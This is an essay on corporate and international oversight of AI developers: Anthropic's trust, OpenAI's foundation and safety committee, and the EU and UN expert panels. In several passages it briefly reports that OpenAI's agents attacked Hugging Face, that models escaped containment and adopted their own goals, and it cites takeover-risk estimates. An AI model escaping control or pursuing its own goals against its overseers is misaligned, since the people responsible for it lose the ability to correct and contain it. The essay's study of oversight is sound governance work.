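Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, describes three ways to change it. The trustees can agree on a change with the board or with the stockholders. A large enough majority of stockholders can also make a change without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power.

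The third route drew the most criticism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If 60% of stockholders could abolish the trust, a few large investors might do so quickly, while a 95% threshold would make it almost impossible. Anthropic's account doesn't give the threshold. In October, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trustees can appoint.

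Anthropic's stock market listing in November changed which stockholders hold power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The holder of that share elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Employees get a special class of stock with votes on only a few matters. Ordinary investors share the remaining 49.9%, and the filing warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

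Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have been left at the company for 90 days, and he expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

The new structure protects the trustees from outside investors who want faster profits, which was the main worry when AI Lab Watch wrote. It gives them much less protection from the founders, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president. The change should please people who trust Amodei but not his investors, though the trust is a weaker outside check on him than its four seats suggest.

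### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later created a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which Anthropic already was, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns about a quarter of the company and appoints all its directors.

A charity cannot simply give away control of its main asset, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had to be satisfied first. They reviewed the plan for about a year and obtained several undertakings:

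- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the stockholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can demand precautions, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
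- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- The attorneys general get advance notice of any important change to the committee's authority.

The first commitment is stricter than anything in Anthropic's published rules. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance profit against the public good, and Anthropic's directors still have to when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

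The OpenAI Foundation has more power over the company than independence from it. In September 2026 a reader commenting on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* counted nine people who sat on both boards, including Sam Altman. Most of the foundation's directors are thus supervising a company board they also sit on. The foundation has also put the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince on both boards.

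Outsiders also know little about how the committee uses its authority. In 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Stopping releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which mostly involved an unreleased model. The committee can require other precautions, so it may have had the authority to act earlier, but outsiders don't know whether it was told enough to do so.

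| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation and committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses new members | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | The foundation's board |
| Power over the company's board | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Appoints and removes every director |
| Direct power over a model | None | The committee can halt a release |
| Who can weaken the arrangement | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | OpenAI, if the attorneys general allow it |
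| Overlap with the company's board | Trustees are not directors | Most foundation directors sit on both boards |

The corporate law scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing. Fried compared OpenAI's position to that of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission when it bought the ice cream company in 2000. The board and the owner later fought in court over sales in the occupied West Bank, and in 2025 the owner introduced rules that disqualified the board's chair. The case suggests that an agreement that looks permanent when a deal is made may not last if it later costs the owners too much money.

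### The crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's directors had already tried to use their strongest power, which was to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked on AI governance, and a third, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist. They did not need anyone's permission. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board.

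Altman returned within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without him. Sutskever himself signed the employees' letter. He, Toner and McCauley left the board, while the fourth director, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined the board.

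The directors had the legal power to fire Altman but few allies, and they hardly explained their decision. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors, but the employees who had to choose sides that weekend never saw it. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If the directors had published even part of their case on the first day, some staff might have hesitated to side with Altman, though the directors may have feared a lawsuit.

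The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 does not prove that safety-minded directors cannot beat commercial interests, though it is often taken as proof. The directors never said they were acting to prevent a dangerous release, and removing a popular chief executive is about the hardest thing a board can do. Delaying one model for a month would threaten the staff's jobs and shares much less, so a safety committee that tried it might succeed.

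Anthropic's trustees would find it harder than OpenAI's old board to replace the chief executive. They would have to persuade their directors or replace them, and those directors would then have to dismiss a founder. Anthropic's employees would also have a formal vote on some matters, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign.

### Choosing the reviewer afterwards

The outgoing directors had wanted an independent investigation as part of the settlement, and the new board agreed to one. Taylor and Summers formed a committee to run it, and in December they hired the law firm WilmerHale.

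They had a better claim to choose the reviewer than anyone else at OpenAI, because neither had been on the board when it dismissed Altman and both sides had accepted them in the negotiations. But they were also responsible for a company that had nearly fallen apart without Altman, so a finding against him would have been very inconvenient for them.

WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary of the firm's findings, but not a full report, and Altman rejoined the board the same day. The firm had concluded that the old board acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. Toner and McCauley responded in a statement that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation,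 and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

Outsiders cannot check whether WilmerHale got everything right, because the client chose the firm, paid it, set its task and decided what to publish. Law firms are good at establishing facts, but they owe confidentiality to whoever hires them. METR and Redwood worked under far from ideal terms at OpenAI, but they wrote their own public report and could mark what was missing. A board that hires a law firm could agree in advance to publish the firm's own summary and let the firm mark what was left out.

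### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he joined Kolter as the second foundation director who is not a member of it. The attorneys general had set a deadline for having two such directors, which was seven weeks away. OpenAI therefore had to fill the seat, but it did not have to choose one of the people in the field best known for worrying about AI risk.

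Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on training models from human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that no part of the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

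Some readers welcomed the appointment because he understands the technology and they trusted him to resign, and explain why, if OpenAI ignored him. Others thought OpenAI would change him before he could influence the company. One former colleague resigned from Constellation, a research centre that hosts many AI safety groups, arguing that association with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with low integrity.

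Readers also asked about the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI used to press departing staff to sign. Christiano said that he had signed the standard one, that he had not mentioned it in public before, and that he holds no OpenAI shares. This matters because the case for trusting him rests largely on his willingness to speak out.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported in November that the board member had more than doubled his one-year estimate of takeover risk. He also said of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". This is good evidence that a director can criticise the industry, but weaker evidence about whether he could criticise a particular OpenAI decision, which he would have learned about in confidence.

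His other ties are harder to manage. He founded the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of, and was one of the first trustees at Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. He also advises the US government's AI evaluation centre, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He is married to one of the Hugging Face investigators, and because METR is one of OpenAI's outside assessors, the safety committee could have to weigh a report that his spouse helped to write. The foundation's announcement covers his recusals in government but mentions none at OpenAI. The foundation should have a rule for that case, and publishing it would answer a fair question while letting OpenAI keep his expertise.

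### What directors owe the company

An outside reviewer's main duty is to give readers accurate findings. A director has to act in the organisation's interests, keep its secrets and share responsibility for its decisions, including those the director voted against. Because directors see more and can vote, they can do more about a danger than an outside reviewer can, but they often cannot tell outsiders that it exists. Their main way to protest publicly is to resign, which they can do only once.

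The law gives directors some duty to look for danger. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), stockholders sued Blue Bell's directors after the company's contaminated ice cream killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board seemed to have made no effort to monitor food safety. An AI developer's board that never asked about escaped models could face a similar suit. But a board that sets up a reasonable reporting system has mostly done its duty, even if the system fails.

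Stockholders can also sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit with the public good. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, so a critic would need about

$2,000,000 ÷ $88.91 ≈ 22,500 shares.

A well-funded campaign group could afford that, but it would probably lose in court. Courts accept any informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person might have made. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who say Anthropic has wide leeway in judging its own benefit to society. OpenAI's undertakings are better in this respect because public officials can enforce them.

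### Would the accord's board committees be independent?

The White House accord also relies on an independent committee of each company's board. Under stock exchange rules, directors usually count as independent if they have not worked for the company in the past three years and have no other relationship that would interfere with their judgement. Most large companies can easily fill a committee with directors who qualify.

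That standard deals with managers, but owners are a bigger problem at several of these companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, Google's two founders control most of those at its parent company, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. A committee member who angered one of them could lose the seat at the next election. Nvidia has no controlling owner, so the same label would mean more there.

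Anthropic could staff its committee entirely with the trust's directors, whom the founders cannot use their share to remove. The committee would then have a stronger claim to independence than most other signatories could make, provided the trustees kept the seats filled. OpenAI could use its Safety and Security Committee if the White House accepts a committee that belongs to the foundation. An informed outsider would still have some reason to doubt either committee, because its members hold their seats as a result of earlier choices by the company or its board.

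### Giving critics a say in appointments

Christiano is a critic of the industry, but OpenAI decided which critic to appoint. It might never have chosen someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated or someone who campaigns against chatbots that harm children.

Outside bodies could nominate some trustees or directors. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, is a working example. Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes and an equal number of board seats, so loggers cannot outvote environmentalists and social groups combined. Despite this power-sharing, Greenpeace, a founding member, left in 2018 because it thought the council's standards did not protect forests consistently.

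Critics can sometimes win board seats through an ordinary election. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund that held about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, got three of its candidates onto the board by persuading larger investors that the company was neglecting climate change. Anthropic's founders could defeat a similar campaign on their own.

Published criteria would be easier to introduce. Anthropic has said it looked for thoughtful people of strong character who understood AI, which gives outsiders nothing specific to check. Better criteria would state how long trustees must have been away from AI companies before joining, how long they must stay away after leaving, and which kinds of expertise the group must always include. The trust could have seen from such a list that it lacked an AI safety specialist.

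In 2025, OpenAI sought formal outside advice on its foundation's philanthropy by convening a commission to consult community groups, and it then published the result. It did not ask the commission who should oversee its models, but the same method would work for those appointments. A commission would propose candidates, and the board would explain publicly why it rejected any of them.

Critics could have an observer who attends board meetings without a vote, as Microsoft had at OpenAI from the end of the 2023 crisis until July 2024. The observer would be bound to secrecy like the directors, and might learn a lot that they could never repeat. The role would be more useful if the observer had the right to publish a short annual statement on whether the board had received the safety information it asked for.

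Critics have so far had the most effect by going through public officials. In 2024, OpenAI planned to end the non-profit's control of the company. Charities, former employees and others objected, many of them directly to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after talks with both offices. The critics only had to agree on what they wanted to stop, not on a candidate. The attorneys general could also ask for a month's notice of each appointment to the safety committee, so that anyone with an objection would have time to send it to them.

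## AI expert panels appointed by the EU and the United Nations

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can hold OpenAI to its promises, but OpenAI still chooses the people who oversee its safety. In 2026 the European Union and the United Nations each appointed a panel of AI experts without giving developers a formal say in who joined. The EU's 60-member panel helps enforce a law, while the UN's 40-member panel writes reports for governments.

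### How the EU chose its panel

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models through a department called the AI Office, which the panel advises. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the selection process:

1. The Commission publishes its criteria and invites applications. The call ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules.
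2. The Commission picks up to 60 experts and puts the other qualified applicants on a reserve list.
3. The members recommend a chair and vice-chair, and the Commission appoints them.
4. Members serve for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. It can also dismiss anyone who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality.

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June, eight and a half months after applications closed. That pace may suit a permanent body, but it would be too slow for an accident investigation.

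Each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have one to three members if qualified people apply. Citizens of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of 60, and they hold 49 on the European Commission's list. The other 11 members include two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one Chinese researcher. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the under-represented gender.

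A panel can satisfy these quotas and still draw heavily on one group of researchers. Three members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belong to the same research centre at the University of Cambridge, and two others used to. All five have different nationalities, so the country limits did not affect them, and the EU has no limit by employer.

Members may not work for an AI provider during their term or hold a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare their interests, including relevant facts about close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

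But the ban does not cover past jobs, so a researcher could join the panel days after leaving OpenAI. It also does not mention shares, though members would have to declare them, and it does not clearly cover contracts held by a member's employer. Hjalmar Wijk, who helped lead the Hugging Face investigation for METR, sits on the panel, and METR signed an agreement with OpenAI in November. Wijk can probably stay, since METR takes no fees from developers, but he should not judge METR's work for the panel. The Commission can keep members off tasks where they have a conflict.

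### Alerts about risky models

The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a general-purpose model may pose a concrete risk at European level or may belong under the Act's stricter rules. More than half the members must vote for it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, which include demanding documents, evaluating the model and ordering the developer to reduce the risk. If it decides not to, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to explain why.

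The panel can also ask for a developer's internal documents. To do so, the member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, and must convince the AI Office that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request is no broader than necessary. If the developer hands them over, only that member and two colleagues may see them. An alert from the full panel needs 31 votes, so at least 28 would have to come from members who had not seen the documents.

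The pay rules may also discourage alerts a little. The Commission pays members to lead or contribute to tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

The panel has already had some influence. After meeting in October to discuss models escaping human control, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to say whether any models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request or gives a misleading answer, whereas the Hugging Face investigators could only ask OpenAI for evidence.

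The Commission's legal power may not reach every case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is testing them. The Commission also has few people to use its powers, with an evaluation unit roughly the size of METR. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

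### How the UN chose its panel

Countries established the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through a resolution adopted by consensus in August 2025. In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to hold an open call and recommend 40 people for three-year terms. He had to balance regions and genders and consider governments' nominations. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not join.

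According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. That is about 65 applicants for each of the 40 places. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. Guterres chose 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

The nationality limit gives influence to countries that use AI but do not build frontier models. It also means the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has only one more seat than Saint Kitts and Nevis. Tech Policy Press published a warning that the limit might exclude some of the best researchers.

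Unlike the EU, the UN allows current employees of AI companies to serve if they disclose their interests when nominated and keep the disclosure up to date. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Some members worked for OpenAI's competitors when the panel examined the attack by OpenAI's agents.

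### The vote in the General Assembly

The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* includes explanations from only two of the four countries that voted against or abstained.

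The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to regulate a technology that would determine economic and strategic competition. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that the United States also called the selection of members "nontransparent". More openness might have answered the complaint about selection, but no choice of members would have satisfied the United States, because it opposed the UN having a panel at all.

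Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member because of his links to Russian institutions and his job at a state-owned bank. It could not vote against him alone because the Assembly had to accept or reject all 40 names together. A government can refuse a single nuclear inspector, and two sides choosing an arbitrator can each strike a few names. But if each of the 193 countries could strike even one name, they could have removed all 40.

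Governments had already argued about their role in the selection. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. These countries wanted governments to have more influence over nominations and some continuing role in guiding the panel. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules for assessing evidence and handling disagreement. Britain voted for the panel and urged its members to publish those rules.

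### What critics say about the UN panel

The panel's preliminary report came out in July. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it included no declarations of individual members' interests. The report listed its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. The critics wrote that this was not evidence of capture, but they wanted a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding and rules on when members must withdraw.

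In September the journalist Nafeez Ahmed went further, alleging in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. The funders named in July do not include developers, but the founding resolution invites private-sector contributions and would not stop developers from contributing later. It does require the UN to make contributions public.

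Tucker and colleagues also thought the panel's July report gave too much space to frontier AI and catastrophe, and too little to inequality and the harms of existing systems. This emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, and the panel did not explain in the report how it had chosen its topics. It also relied on evidence from developers while warning that developers assess their own systems.

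That reliance is hard to avoid because the resolution limits the panel to analysing existing research and gives it no right to see companies' records. The panel published its first brief on a specific incident, the Hugging Face attack, less than four weeks after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio says in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the attack combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

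In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accused the panel of treating a company's failure as a technical mystery and neglecting the company's legal liability. This is partly unfair, since the panel did say that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But it called the agents' ability to adopt their own goals the graver concern, a judgement that a different 40 experts might not have made. The panel also had much less published evidence about OpenAI's managers than about its agents, because the investigators at OpenAI had agreed not to examine the company's safeguards.

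### The International AI Safety Report

A third group, which writes the International AI Safety Report, separates scientific work from political representation. Governments agreed to commission the report at a summit in Britain in November 2023, and the British government appointed Bengio to chair it. The writers are researchers recruited for their expertise, with no quota by country. Governments name an advisory panel. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers. The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to publish. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have also reviewed drafts.

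| | EU panel | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The Commission, after an open call | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list, after an open call | Britain appointed the chair, who leads a team of recruited writers |
| Formal balance | One to three members from each European country; gender tie-break | At most two of any nationality or employer; balance of regions and genders | Countries nominate advisers |
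| Staff of AI companies | Barred from membership | May be members if they disclose interests | May comment on drafts |
| Access to company records | Through the AI Office | None by right | None by right |
| Power to prompt enforcement | Alerts to the AI Office | None | None |

This division of labour lets a country be heard without supplying one of the writers. It also makes the report depend heavily on its chair, whom a single government chose. In 2025 that government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was his position as chair. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a funding programme that supports a project he leads. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, argues that each role could be properly managed without anyone checking the roles in combination.

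Bengio also sits on the EU panel, which gives him a prominent place in all three bodies. He is one of the world's most respected AI researchers, and each body had good reason to want him. But agreement among the three should not count as three separate opinions. Someone who thinks Bengio exaggerates the risk of catastrophe would have the same objection to each.

### Independence from the appointing government

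The EU's arrangement deals with much of what critics disliked about OpenAI's choice of METR. The Commission advertised the places, published its criteria and pays the members itself. A developer cannot end the panel's work by withdrawing an invitation.

The members depend on the Commission instead. It appoints them, decides whether to renew their terms, gives them most of their tasks and decides what to do about their alerts. A Commission that wanted to attract AI investment could quietly close an inconvenient alert and replace the members who sent it once their two-year terms ended. Non-renewable terms of four or five years would reduce that pressure. The AI Office could also publish its reasons whenever it closed an alert, leaving out trade secrets.

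Developers have a different reason to worry about the panel. Four of its members, Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald, helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law. Meta was objecting to the code, not the panel, but a company that thinks the experts wrote unreasonable rules is unlikely to see them as neutral advisers on enforcement.

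Excluding current employees also deprives the EU panel of people with recent experience of frontier models. Former employees, such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both worked at OpenAI, can fill some of the gap, but the field moves so fast that their inside knowledge soon goes out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise in which nobody with direct ties to industry or government would sit on the main committee, but each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. This would let company staff explain how a model works without voting on whether it is safe.

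Executives already have another way to be heard at the UN. Common Dreams reported that the UN's telecommunications agency convened a separate commission on AI in July, with the head of Salesforce as a co-chair and the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic among its members. The UN therefore has less reason to give companies' employees seats on the panel that assesses those companies.
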